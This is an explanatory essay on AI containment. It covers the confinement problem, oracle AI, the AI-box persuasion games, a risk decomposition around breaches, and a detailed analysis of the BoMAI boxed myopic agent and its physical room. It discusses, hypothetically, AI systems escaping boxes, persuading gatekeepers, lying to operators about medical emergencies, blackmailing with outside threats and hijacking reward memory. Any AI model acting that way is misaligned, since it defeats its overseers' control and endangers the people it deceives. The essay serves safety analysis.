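# Can an AI safety argument rest on a sealed box? Containment and how its failure is modelled

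## What is a containment layer, and when does a safety argument rest on one?

A containment layer is a physical or technical barrier that operators put around an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through routes they have chosen. Examples include a sealed room, an isolated computer and a software sandbox (a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine). The everyday word is "box", and writers on AI safety also speak of boxing, containing or confining an AI. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats these three words as synonyms.

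Boxes appeal to people who worry about AI because they seem to avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is checking what a highly capable system is aiming at. Nobody has a dependable way to do that, whereas engineers have long experience of checking walls, locks and cables. A developer might therefore argue that a system's aims don't matter much because it is in a box. That would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its strength depends on how often boxes fail and what happens when one does.

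Suppose a language model runs on a single machine in a locked room, with no network connection. An operator types questions, and the model's answers appear as text on a screen. The room and the machine's isolation make up the box. A channel is any route by which information or influence crosses the box's boundary. The keyboard and screen are the permitted channels. The machine also has channels that nobody chose, because it draws power, gives off heat, makes noise, and occasionally needs someone to carry in an update.

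A breach happens whenever influence crosses the boundary by a route the operators did not permit. The cause may be a flaw in the hardware or software, or a wrong setting, such as a wireless card that everyone believed was off. It may also be a person, such as an operator who plugs in a network cable after reading something persuasive on the screen.

Now suppose the model describes a new drug, the operator passes the description to a laboratory, and the drug poisons people. There was no breach, because the text left through the screen as the operators intended. Better locks might have stopped the cable, but they would not have prevented the poisonings. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by Babcock and the same co-authors, makes a matching distinction between the container, which supplies the mechanism, and the developers, who have to set the policy on who may communicate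 with the system and through what medium. The mechanism can work perfectly and still enforce a bad policy.

### The confinement problem

The idea of containment predates the worry about AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers how a customer who runs someone else's program on private data can stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

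Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files or other storage that the confined program can write and another program can read. Legitimate channels have a proper use but can carry extra information. For example, the owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the program could encode a few bits in it. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. A program can vary how heavily it loads the computer to signal to another program that measures the computer's performance. Such a channel is slow and noisy, but a suitable code will get a message through as long as the effect is not exactly zero.

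Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical" because even routine operating system services can leak information. The workable alternative was to let the customer specify everything the program sends into its legitimate and covert channels, and to have the operating system enforce this. Enforcement can take a lot of resources, so Lampson also allowed a less demanding policy, which limits how much information a covert channel can carry and accepts the remaining leakage. Containment in this sense is already probabilistic and only has to be good enough.

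All of this assumes a complete list of channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could produce one for a system of even moderate complexity. Designers in 2026 still make the same assumption. *Kairos* (2026), a scheme for policing AI agents, sends every outside effect through a small fixed set of channels and assumes there are no others. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) needs an equivalent assumption before its mathematical guarantee about an agent's surrounding software applies to the real world. For the machine in the locked room, this means assuming that the keyboard and screen are the only channels.

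Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the problem to AI and named it the Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem. The AI version differs from Lampson's in two ways. Lampson was concerned with secrets leaking to an accomplice who was listening for them, while an AI box has to stop influence of any kind, whether or not there is an accomplice. Lampson's program could also use only the methods its author had built into it, while a capable AI system might look for channels that its developers had never thought of.

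### Oracles, and the person at the screen

Total isolation is no more practical for AI than it was in 1973. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), judged a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". Such a system would be pointless because a machine that knows nothing of the real world cannot help with a real problem, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) observes, and neither can a machine whose output nobody reads.

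In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the natural compromise of leaving one narrow channel open. Their "oracle AI" acts on the world only by answering questions, as the model in the locked room does. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, from the same line of work, calls oracles "not particularly safe", because people can fall into traps, be manipulated or come to depend on the answers. It still describes them as strictly safer than AIs that act freely, and notes that developers can add further precautions. The word "strictly" seems a little strong. The claim holds if people are as suspicious of the oracle's answers as they would be of an unboxed system's, but a locked room may well make them less suspicious.

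*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the *If Anyone Builds It* online companion to a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a blunter objection. Suppose the AI can speak only to one person, Alice, and developers hope to get miraculous technology from it. Alice will have to carry out many steps she doesn't understand, so the AI can act in the world through her, even if it never tricks her or breaches the box. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about software permissions. Read-only access to a database stops a system from altering the data, but the system may still have other ways to cause harm if its outputs influence people.

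How much this proves depends on what Alice asks for. She can't check the plans for a machine that no human could have designed, but a separate program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, so far less can be hidden in it. How narrow a permitted channel is therefore depends not only on its bandwidth but also on how much of its output people act on without being able to check it.

The AI might also talk Alice into opening the door, and in 2002 Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate this to people who gave a common reply to warnings about AI, that a human gatekeeper could always say no. He offered to play the AI against them over a private text chat for at least two hours, and to pay the gatekeeper for holding out ($10 in the first game, $20 in the second). Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, won one, lost two, and stopped. Others took up the game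 with similarly mixed results. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reports beating one opponent, then accepting the two highest bidders among many challengers and losing to both.

The early wins weaken the claim that a person who can't imagine being persuaded can't be persuaded. They provide almost no evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would give way. The players chose themselves, the stakes were tiny compared with those of a real release, and the rules forbid anyone to reveal what was said, so nobody else can study why a gatekeeper yielded. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A real gatekeeper would have colleagues and far more to lose, which would make yielding less likely, but a real AI might be a much better persuader than any human.

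The scoring also limits the games, because only a voluntary release counts as a win for the AI side. A gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to get loose has not lost. The games therefore cover a breach through a person but leave out the drug and the blueprint, which may be the more likely way for a boxed system to do harm.

### Splitting the risk

The distinction between harm that follows a breach and harm that needs none can be written as an equation. Fix a period, say one year of operation, and a harm serious enough to care about. Then

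P(harm) = P(breach) × P(harm given breach) + P(no breach) × P(harm given no breach)

This is ordinary probability theory and requires no assumptions about AI. P(breach) is the chance of at least one breach during the year. The poisonous drug belongs in the last factor.

Suppose the box around the isolated machine has a 1% chance of being breached during the year. The table compares three systems that could be inside it. All the figures are invented.

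| System in the box | P(harm given breach) | P(harm given no breach) | P(harm) with the box | P(harm) if a breach were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, aims unknown, answers checked | 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 50% |
| Weak, answers checked | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Capable, aims unknown, answers acted on unchecked | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 50% |

For the top row, the sum is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.00599. The box cuts the risk roughly eighty-fold, and most of the remaining risk comes from the chance of a breach. Doubling that chance to 2% almost doubles the total, to 1.1%. A safety argument for this system therefore rests fully on the box, because an error in the estimated chance of a breach causes a nearly proportional error in the total risk.

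With the weak system, a breach hardly matters, since doubling its chance raises the total risk only from 0.101% to 0.102%. The box may be good practice, but the safety argument rests on the system's weakness. In the bottom row, a breach would be just as bad as in the top one, but even a perfect box would lower the risk only from 5.5% to 5%, so the money would be better spent on checking answers.

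Rearranging the equation shows that the total probability of harm equals P(harm given no breach) plus P(breach) times the difference between P(harm given a breach) and P(harm given no breach). If that difference is small, the quality of the containment has little effect on the total. A safety argument rests on containment only when harm would be likely after a breach and unlikely without one, so developers rely on containment most in the cases where its failure would be worst.

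Published safety cases divide risk similarly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a company called RobotCorp, in which the chance of harm involving no human malice must stay below 1 in 20,000. Half of that allowance goes to honest mistakes and half, 1 in 40,000, to scheming, where the AI deliberately works against its developers. If a box alone had to keep the risk from scheming within its limit, and half of breaches led to harm, the chance of a breach would have to stay below 1 in 20,000. That would leave no allowance for harm the AI caused through its on-screen output.

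### What the box is for

The same locked room can play different roles in a safety argument. At one extreme, it is the only ground for safety. The developers concede that they know nothing reassuring about the system's aims, so they must treat harm given breach as likely, and their argument depends entirely on P(breach) being low. Some research proposals come close to this. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design an agent that shares a sealed room with its operator, and their argument that it would not seek outside power depends on the room staying sealed. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) goes further, placing many superintelligent systems in separate boxes but leaving the construction of the boxes out of scope. It does acknowledge that more boxes mean a greater chance that at least one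 system escapes.

A box can also be one layer among several. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining dissimilar containment mechanisms with intrusion detection, so that a bug in one mechanism does not defeat them all. Moon and Varshney likewise want an ordinary sandbox underneath their verified software, to limit the damage from faults their proof does not cover. Layers other than containment, such as training that improves a system's aims or monitoring that catches trouble early, lower P(harm given breach), so the safety argument can still hold after a breach.

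The box may instead only have to give researchers time and alert its operators when something is wrong. Babcock and colleagues say that containment is not a long-term solution. They value it for testing systems while researchers work on more robust kinds of safety, and for protecting tripwires, which are detectors that shut a system down when it behaves suspiciously. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes using a box mainly as an alarm. Developers put an inner box inside a stronger outer one and give the AI an objective that leads it, once it is able, to break out of the inner box and press a shutdown button. This is the developers' signal to stop building stronger systems. A breach of the inner box is welcome if it happens before any system can get through the outer one and if the developers do stop.

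A quick way to tell these uses apart is to ask how much of the argument would remain without the containment layer. In the first row of the table, none of it would remain.

### Two unknowns

An argument of that kind depends on P(breach), for which there is no established figure. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) simulates such failures and acknowledges that its rates cannot be checked against a real-world frequency because none exists. Breaches do happen. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares several from 2026 and separates boundaries that AI agents defeated from boundaries that people had misconfigured. The remaining questions are how likely a breach of a particular box is over a particular period, and what evidence could support a low estimate.

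The other unknown is whether the system's own aims change that likelihood. Unlike water in a tank, an AI system that stood to gain from getting out might search for weaknesses, and a flaw that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years could then matter within days. If so, the systems in the table should not all have the same 1% chance of a breach. If the capable system's efforts raise its chance to 10%, with the wall unchanged, the risk in the top row rises from 0.6% to 5.1%.

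## How could a box remove the motive to escape?

A system that stands to gain from escaping is harder to contain, and one remedy is to ensure that it gains nothing by escaping. Cohen and colleagues proposed a design that aims to do this, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It consists of a sealed room, a learning algorithm to run inside it, and a proof that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm will eventually have no reason to influence the outside world. Unusually, the main purpose of the walls is to stop outside events from changing the score the agent is trying to raise.

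BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns to pick actions that earn it a high numerical reward. Developers give the reward when a task goes well, so the program normally has to do the task to earn it. But a program capable enough to take control of its surroundings could set its own reward to the maximum, keep people from interfering, and ignore the task. Cohen and colleagues call this reward hijacking. They regard it as correct behaviour for something that maximises reward, not as a malfunction, and see it as one case of a broader thesis that agents with goals tend to seek power.

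### The room and its rules

BoMAI interacts with a human operator in episodes, and the rewards from an episode cannot change after it ends. The operator enters the room and starts the episode, and the door locks. At each step, the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator replies with a text and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit.

The operator can leave early by pressing a button. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and fills in every remaining step with a blank text and a reward of 0. No new episode begins until an operator starts one. The computer has no outside connection and runs a formally verified operating system, one mathematically proven to meet its specification. Cohen and colleagues assume that no information can leave the room while the door is shut.

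The agent is also myopic, which means it chooses actions only for the reward of its current episode. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, and the operator has given a reward of 0.8 at each of the first 12, for a total of 9.6. If the operator now leaves to run an errand that the agent suggested, the total stays at 9.6 however the errand turns out. If the operator stays and keeps giving 0.8 at each step, the total reaches 16. The agent would therefore lose 6.4 points if the operator left, and nothing the errand achieved outside could make up for them, because rewards from later episodes don't count.

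The operator is there because some tasks, such as proposing a promising research agenda, need a human to score them. For simpler tasks, an automatic scorer could take the operator's place. Cohen and colleagues state explicitly that having a person in the room is not a safety measure.

### Following the arrows

Cohen and colleagues draw the setup as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. During an episode, each action affects the state of the room, which includes the operator, and the state of the room affects the next text and the next reward. The outside world has its own state, and no arrow connects it to the room during an episode. Between episodes the operator can leave and come back, so one arrow runs from the room to the outside world and another runs from the outside world to the room at the start of the next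 episode.

The arrows from an action in episode 5 lead to rewards by two routes. One stays inside the room and reaches the remaining rewards of episode 5. The other goes out of the door, through the outside world and back into the room, but by then episode 6 has begun, so it reaches only the rewards of episode 6 and later. The agent chose its action to maximise only the rewards of episode 5, so the action's effects on the outside world cannot change any reward the agent was trying to maximise.

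The argument needs both the box and the myopia. A boxed agent that cared about all its future rewards would have a reason to influence the outside world, because changes there could raise its later rewards. A myopic agent without a box could also have a reason to do so, because outside events could affect its reward before the episode ended.

The agent is therefore indifferent to the outside world, which is weaker than wanting to leave it unharmed. The operator eventually leaves remembering the agent's texts, which can then affect the world in many ways. The agent has no reason to seek or avoid harmful effects. For example, it would still be rewarded for a poisonous drug recipe if the recipe impressed the operator.

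### What the agent has to learn

Cohen and colleagues find two gaps in their own argument. The first is that the diagram describes the real situation, but the agent acts on its beliefs, and it doesn't know at first that the walls are opaque or that opening the door ends the episode.

To close it, they rely on how BoMAI learns. The agent has an enormous list of world-models, which are programs that take the history so far and the agent's next action and give probabilities for the operator's next text and reward. Each model starts with a prior weight. The agent updates these weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted well gain weight relative to those that predicted badly. At the start of each episode, the agent picks the most probable model and follows the plan that would earn the most reward in that episode if the model were true.

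In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead of the agent. The agent calls on the mentor with a probability proportional to how much it expects to learn from doing so, capped at 1. This means the agent doesn't have to explore by itself, which could involve trying dangerous actions to see what they do.

If the agent's lists include both the true world and the mentor's true way of acting, the agent consults the mentor less and less, because it began with a finite amount of uncertainty. (Formally, the expected sum of the squared consultation probabilities over all episodes is finite.) Under the same condition, its expected reward per episode ends up at least as high as the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues suspect that it would end up far higher, because no human learns everything their observations could teach them. These results matter for safety arguments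 because it would be easy to make an agent unambitious if it never had to do anything useful.

The same mathematics shows that the agent's predictions about the consequences of its own behaviour converge on the truth. But accurate predictions do not guarantee an accurate understanding of where the reward comes from, so the agent may not discover that outside influence is useless, and the first gap may not close by itself.

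### The memory cell

The second gap is that the episode's rewards, which are supposed to be final by the time the door opens, could still be altered. Cohen and colleagues point out that the operator types a number and the computer stores it in a memory cell, which someone could later change.

Suppose the operator types 0.7. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator typed, while in another it is whatever number ends up in the memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models have predicted the same rewards so far, and no amount of ordinary experience can distinguish them.

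The two models lead to very different plans. Under the operator model, nothing outside the room is useful to the agent. Under the memory model, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that ends with a 1 in the cell. An agent that adopted this model would have a motive to influence the outside world even though the walls, the door and the rules were unchanged. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a diagram with nice properties doesn't guarantee an agent that behaves nicely.

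Since data can't settle the choice between these models, the agent's prior weights have to do it.

### Charging for memory

The repair relies on a difference in what the two models have to compute and when. Under the operator model, the walls keep the outside effects of episode 5 from mattering until the episode is over, so a program that embodies this model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and compute those effects afterwards. Under the memory model, the rewards of episode 5 depend on what someone later does to a memory cell, so the program has to work out those later events before it can output the rewards.

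Cohen and colleagues turn this into a rule about memory. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes the predicted texts and rewards on a third. For working memory, it has a short tape of ℓ cells and another of unlimited length. During an episode, it can't move along the unlimited tape, so it has to work with the short one. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape freely but can't output predictions.

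The prior then makes cells on the short tape expensive:

w(ν) ∝ β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

Here w(ν) is the weight that world-model ν has before the agent has seen any data. Each extra memory cell multiplies this weight by β. If β is 0.1, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with a ten-billionth of the other's weight, other things being equal. Only memory used during an episode counts, so a model can simulate the outside world in any detail between episodes without a penalty. This matters because the true world is complicated and the proof requires it to be on the agent's list of models.

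A journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), closed a loophole in this penalty. A Turing machine can also store information in its internal states, and doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one more cell of tape. The later prior therefore penalises ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of states. The argument has the same structure in both versions.

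### The assumption that carries the proof

The memory penalty helps only if models that give the agent a motive to influence the world outside the box need more memory than models that don't. Cohen and colleagues assume this, and stating the assumption requires two definitions.

A world-model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The number typed by the operator is such a feature, but the final contents of the memory cell are not, because an action could lead to an outside event that changes them. An agent that plans with a benign model has no motive to influence the outside world, which is what the paper means by "unambitious".

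A world-model is *ε-accurate on-policy* after a given episode if the probabilities it assigns to everything that could happen from then on, given how the agent actually behaves, are within ε of the true ones. This standard is demanding because it covers the infinite future, but it doesn't test the model's predictions about actions the agent never takes.

The Space Requirements Assumption can then be put as follows:

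*If ε is small enough, then with probability 1, every world-model that is both non-benign and ε-accurate on-policy uses more memory during an episode than μ does.*

Here μ is a perfectly accurate model of the world. Intuitively, benign and non-benign models both have to track the room, but a non-benign one also has to track part of the outside world, which takes extra space.

This seems plausible for the memory-cell model, but the assumption also covers other kinds of model. As Cohen and colleagues note in the journal version, a non-benign model need not represent anything recognisable. The intuition about tracking two things instead of one doesn't apply to such a model, so there is less reason to expect it to need extra memory. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because μ has to be perfect while its rivals only have to be very nearly perfect. A rival could save a few memory cells by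 simplifying its model of the room, then use them for a crude model of the outside. The strict definition of accuracy allows few such savings, but nobody has proved that it rules them out.

Cohen and colleagues tested the assumption in a loose form, asking whether models of larger environments need more memory. For each of ten simple control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments, they chose the program with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the leaderboard median. They measured a network's size by the width of its widest hidden layer and compared this with the number of variables describing the task. Tasks with more variables tended to have wider networks. The network for balancing a pole on a cart, which has 4 variables, had a width of 24, while the network for a walking robot with 24 variables had a width of 400.

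The trend is uneven. A harder version of the walking task has the same 24 variables but used a network of width 1,600, and a pendulum task with 3 variables used a narrower network than a car task with 2. A network's width also depends on its programmer, who may choose one far larger than the task requires. More importantly, these are ten separate tasks, whereas the assumption is about a room compared with the same room plus part of its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues call that comparison the natural next test and say they had found no data for it. They present the ten tasks as a sign that the assumption is testable and "certainly do not claim to settle the matter".

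### From the assumption to the theorem

The proof has two stages. The first is a lemma about memory, which doesn't mention benign models at all.

*Lemma 1. As β approaches 0, the following probability approaches 1, whatever policy the agent follows: there is some episode after which the agent's chosen world-model never uses more memory than μ.*

A large enough penalty on memory use will probably keep models that need more memory than μ from being chosen in the long run. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues combine all such models into one and compare its predictions with those of μ. Because the data come from the process that μ describes, the combined model can predict better than μ only by luck, and it is unlikely to do so by a wide margin. The probability that its record keeps returning to at least c times as good as that of μ is at most 1/c.

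Every model in the lump is also penalised for at least one more cell than μ is. Lowering β therefore shrinks the lump's total weight relative to μ's, until μ starts with more than c times as much. If μ starts with 1,000 times the lump's weight, the chance that high-memory models keep returning to the top is below 1 in 1,000. Lowering β further can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

The safety result combines this lemma with the assumption.

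*Theorem 5 (Eventual Benignity). As β approaches 0, the following probability approaches 1: there is some episode after which the agent's chosen world-model is always benign.*

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent never stops choosing non-benign models. A general result about Bayesian prediction shows that, with probability 1, its chosen models eventually become ε-accurate. The Space Requirements Assumption then implies that the non-benign ones use more memory than μ. But by Lemma 1, the agent will probably have stopped choosing models that use more memory than μ. This contradiction means that the agent must eventually settle on benign models, except for the small chance that Lemma 1 allows.

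### How much this guarantees

Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance that the agent never settles down. The theorem shows that some value of β is small enough to meet this limit, but it doesn't give that value. For any particular β, the probability that the agent settles down may stay below 1. The head start in Lemma 1 depends on μ's prior weight relative to its rivals, which nobody knows for the real world.

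The theorem also doesn't establish when the change happens. It could come in the tenth episode or the trillionth, because the proof puts no limit on how long the agent takes to become accurate. The operators would have no way to tell that the dangerous period was over, since a benign model and a non-benign one can make the same predictions about everything the agent actually does.

Lowering β makes the agent more likely to end up unambitious, but it probably also keeps the agent confused for longer. At β = 0.01, a crude model that needs 100 fewer memory cells than μ starts with an advantage of a factor of 10^200 from the memory penalty alone, and μ can overcome it only by predicting better over many episodes.

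Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum post in which Michael Cohen presented an earlier version of the design. The point doesn't depend on the details of that version, which are obsolete. To act on a false belief about its reward, the agent must be using a model that makes wrong predictions about the agent's own actions. Each wrong prediction lowers the model's probability. This can happen only finitely many times, so the agent would eventually stop acting on ambitions outside the box even if models were not penalized for using memory.

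Christiano pointed out that a guarantee about behaviour in the limit can mean little, because an agent would satisfy it even if it learned to leave the world alone by trying to take it over and failing several times. He noted that results of this kind implicitly assume that nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime. Cohen replied that the aim was a proof in which the agent becomes safe for reasons that don't involve dangerous trial and error. That aim is a good reason to penalise memory use, but the benefit would come mostly in the early episodes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

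### Before the guarantee begins

Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument for the early period. The agent will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens early, and the episodes in which the mentor chooses the actions make this easy to teach. That fact is simple, whereas a workable plan for the outside world requires detailed knowledge of a place the agent never observes directly. The agent should therefore learn that leaving is useless long before it could do anything dangerous by leaving. They also argue that an outcome with probability close to 1 doesn't come about by accident, so the same pressures probably act on the agent throughout its life. They expect some readers to be unconvinced by what they call "this hand-waving".

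The first part is fairly persuasive against the simplest worry, that the agent will send the operator out on an errand in the hope of a better score. It does less about the memory cell. Opening the door early teaches the agent that the remaining steps earn 0, but not that nobody can later alter the rewards already stored, and the memory model depends on that second belief. Protection there has to come from the penalty on memory use, which must work while the agent's world-models are still inaccurate.

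Another idea is to let the mentor choose every action for the first thousand or million episodes, until the dangerous period has passed. Cohen considered this in the forum discussion of the earlier design and found that it helps only partly. The guarantee depends on the agent's model accurately predicting the results of the agent's own choices. Those predictions aren't tested while the mentor is choosing, so a longer mentoring period postpones that part of the learning.

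In the invented example used earlier, a capable system's efforts raised the chance of a breach from 1% to 10%. BoMAI gives a reason to expect the lower figure eventually, but only the informal argument supports it for the first year of operation, which is probably the year a safety case would have to cover.

### The operator is still in the room

Even with a benign model, the agent has strong reason to influence the operator, the one person it can reach. It earns reward for convincing answers, and correct answers help only as far as the operator can recognise them. Wei Dai, another participant in the forum discussion, gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent does better by answering no, because an operator who leaves for hospital ends the episode, and the remaining steps earn 0. Cohen accepted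 that the design suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room.

Cohen and colleagues treat this kind of deception as a fault that developers can fix by experiment, since it isn't catastrophic. A team that found a fault in one proposal could go back in, ask for the best argument against the next one, and get better at judging proposals over time. The journal version puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so neither gains by sending the operator out to rig the result. It is less certain that the faults would be minor. Dai worried that ideas could win over the operator, spread outside and do great damage, even if the agent never aimed at it.

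Cohen and colleagues regard blackmail as more serious than deception. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it received a high reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat because it doesn't care what happens outside. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works if the operator can tell which actions would carry out the threat, or can refrain from acting on anything in the conversation. They acknowledge that an operator might unknowingly act on the agent's behalf.

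### An algorithm nobody can run

No computer could run BoMAI, which Cohen and colleagues describe as "wildly intractable". The true world has to be among its world-models, so the agent must in effect simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives to find the most probable one. It must then search every possible plan for the episode. They compare the design to minimax, the textbook method of searching a game to its end, which in its pure form is impractical for chess or Go but had to exist before anyone could conceive of a program like AlphaZero. They hope that developers who find a practical route to general intelligence will be able to add the room, the episodes and the memory charge to it. The proof applies to the exact algorithm, so each addition would need a new analysis.

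The myopic part has already moved closer to practice. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an agent optimises only the immediate result of each step, while an overseer's approval accounts for longer-term effects. Using the same arrow notation, the paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

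This approach gives up the sealed room and shortens the horizon from an episode to a single step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, much as BoMAI has an incentive to influence the operator. The theorem also concerns the diagram rather than a trained agent, so the memory cell example still applies. A trained agent could predict accurately throughout training and still be wrong about where its reward comes from.

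## What does that argument assume about the walls?

BoMAI's safety theorem starts from a diagram in which nothing connects the room to the outside world during an episode. Someone would have to build such a room. Proposals that rely on a box often leave that job to others, as *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* does, but Cohen and colleagues sketch the room in an appendix and list the physical facts it depends on. They call the room elaborate but "well within the budget of a nation or a large company".

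### The room

The operator sits in a glass box. Around it is a near-vacuum, then a concrete box, then a second near-vacuum, and then an outer concrete box with a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that blocks radio waves and similar radiation. Every layer has an airtight door. The computer is set in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, so the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass.

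One of these beams is the exit button. Blocking it ends the episode, fills the gaps with air and unlocks the doors. If the pressure in either gap rises without the beam having been blocked, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less hazardous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

The argument depends on the glass box containing only a person and some clothes, which limits what the person could do. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen suggested a task with no human scorer, in which an automated system would read the agent's text as the recipe for a protein, make the protein and measure how it behaved. He added that the example "invites renewed focus on the impermeability of the box". A laboratory has far more energy and moving parts than a person, so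 a box containing one would need a new analysis.

### Three assumptions and a limit

Cohen and colleagues make three physical assumptions:

1. Information can travel through space only by waves in matter (such as sound), moving pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes.
3. The operator can't control their emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

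Given these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues argue that a designer could prevent the operator from sending more than X bits of information to the outside world during an episode. Vibration is the hardest route to close, because something solid has to hold up the glass box unless the whole apparatus is in orbit. The second assumption keeps the operator's energy modest. Very low frequencies can't carry much information before the episode ends, and very high ones need more energy than the operator has, so the builders only have to deal with a finite band in between. One part of the support would damp vibrations in that band, and another would add enough random noise to mask whatever was left. Cohen and colleagues suggest a damping method based on noise cancelling, but they don't claim to have solved the engineering problem rigorously.

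They describe the remaining routes as "esoteric". For instance, a person blocks slightly more neutrinos (particles that pass through almost everything) than air does, so a good enough detector outside could in theory follow the operator's movements. But a typical person blocks only one neutrino every few years.

This argument limits leakage but doesn't rule it out. It resembles the less demanding policy that Lampson allowed in 1973, which accepts a small enough leak. However, the diagram behind the safety theorem has no arrow for a small leak, and the appendix gives no value for X. The number of bits also doesn't measure danger. Twenty bits can pick out one message from about a million, but a single bit would be enough to cause harm if something outside were already set up to act on it.

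However, a small outward leak could do harm without giving the agent a motive to cause it. The leak would help the agent raise its score only if the agent's influence left the room, changed something outside, and came back to alter a reward before the episode ended. The appendix considers only outward leaks, so if X is more than zero, the builders also need to know what can get in.

### The computer in the wall

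The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues say, fairly, that all results in computer science assume this. But the assumption has an unusual role here, because tampering could give BoMAI a motive, whereas it would usually make an ordinary program produce a wrong answer.

In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues call silicon "a famously mutable substrate". If someone altered the memory cell that stores the reward, and the agent received the altered number, a model in which the cell sets the reward would predict better than one in which the operator's typing sets it. The agent would then have evidence that it could increase its reward by changing the cell.

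The walls keep the operator away from the hardware only during an episode. Between episodes the doors open, and a technician may need to repair the machine. The verified operating system protects against certain software faults, but it can't stop the technician from installing a bad chip.

The exit mechanism could also fail. Suppose a wiring fault lets the operator leave without ending the episode. The agent can then still earn rewards while a person it has influenced is outside, so the diagram is wrong even though every wall is intact. This would be a misconfiguration, where the real boundary differs from the one the operators think they have. It requires no exotic physics and seems much more likely than a message sent by neutrino.

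### Could anyone list every channel?

Cohen first described the room in 2019, in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. One participant called the design thorough as engineering but would not trust it to hold a superintelligent AI, because "the unknown unknowns remain too big a factor". Cohen had already given a partial answer, which was that people could shut BoMAI down or change the room if they ever discovered a new way for information to travel, and that until then nobody outside could detect such a signal. The critic replied that an unknown channel might still have effects that nobody had to detect, such as pushing matter around or feeding into another channel that does reach people.

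The critic argued more broadly that a proof can only show something to be impossible under some model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI might understand physics better than humans do. Cohen accepted this. But he thought it extremely unlikely that, under the true laws of physics, an isolated person or computer with a reasonable limit on its energy could send information by a route missing from the list, so a proof that depends on the list would still be useful.

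This answer is fairly convincing about undiscovered physics, because physicists have studied matter at everyday energies very thoroughly and a person in a glass box can't reach any others. But a list can also be incomplete because its author overlooked something already known. Cohen's 2019 sketch doesn't mention the solid support, which the published appendix treats as one of the two greatest difficulties, along with the imperfect vacuum. It doesn't mention neutrinos either. Revising the design caught these omissions, but a careful author's first list had still left out a major problem that involved only ordinary physics.

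The critic also pointed out that the room needs a computer, a power supply, cooling and fresh air. Cohen proposed putting the computer and its power supply in the inner concrete wall, limiting how fast the machine could draw power, and perhaps providing an oxygen tank and some ice on the floor. He expected the outer vacuum and the Faraday cage to block the computer's own sound and light. However, the published argument sets its limit only on information about the operator's behaviour. It includes no similar analysis of the computer, although the agent controls the computer more directly than any other part of the system.

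### Does the agent need both safeguards?

The same critic then argued that the box doesn't need to be secure if the AI doesn't want to get out, and that an AI that can't get out doesn't need to be safe but also won't be very useful. The critic thought BoMAI wouldn't want to get out, provided that manipulating the operator was easier than escaping, and concluded that the box didn't have to be perfect.

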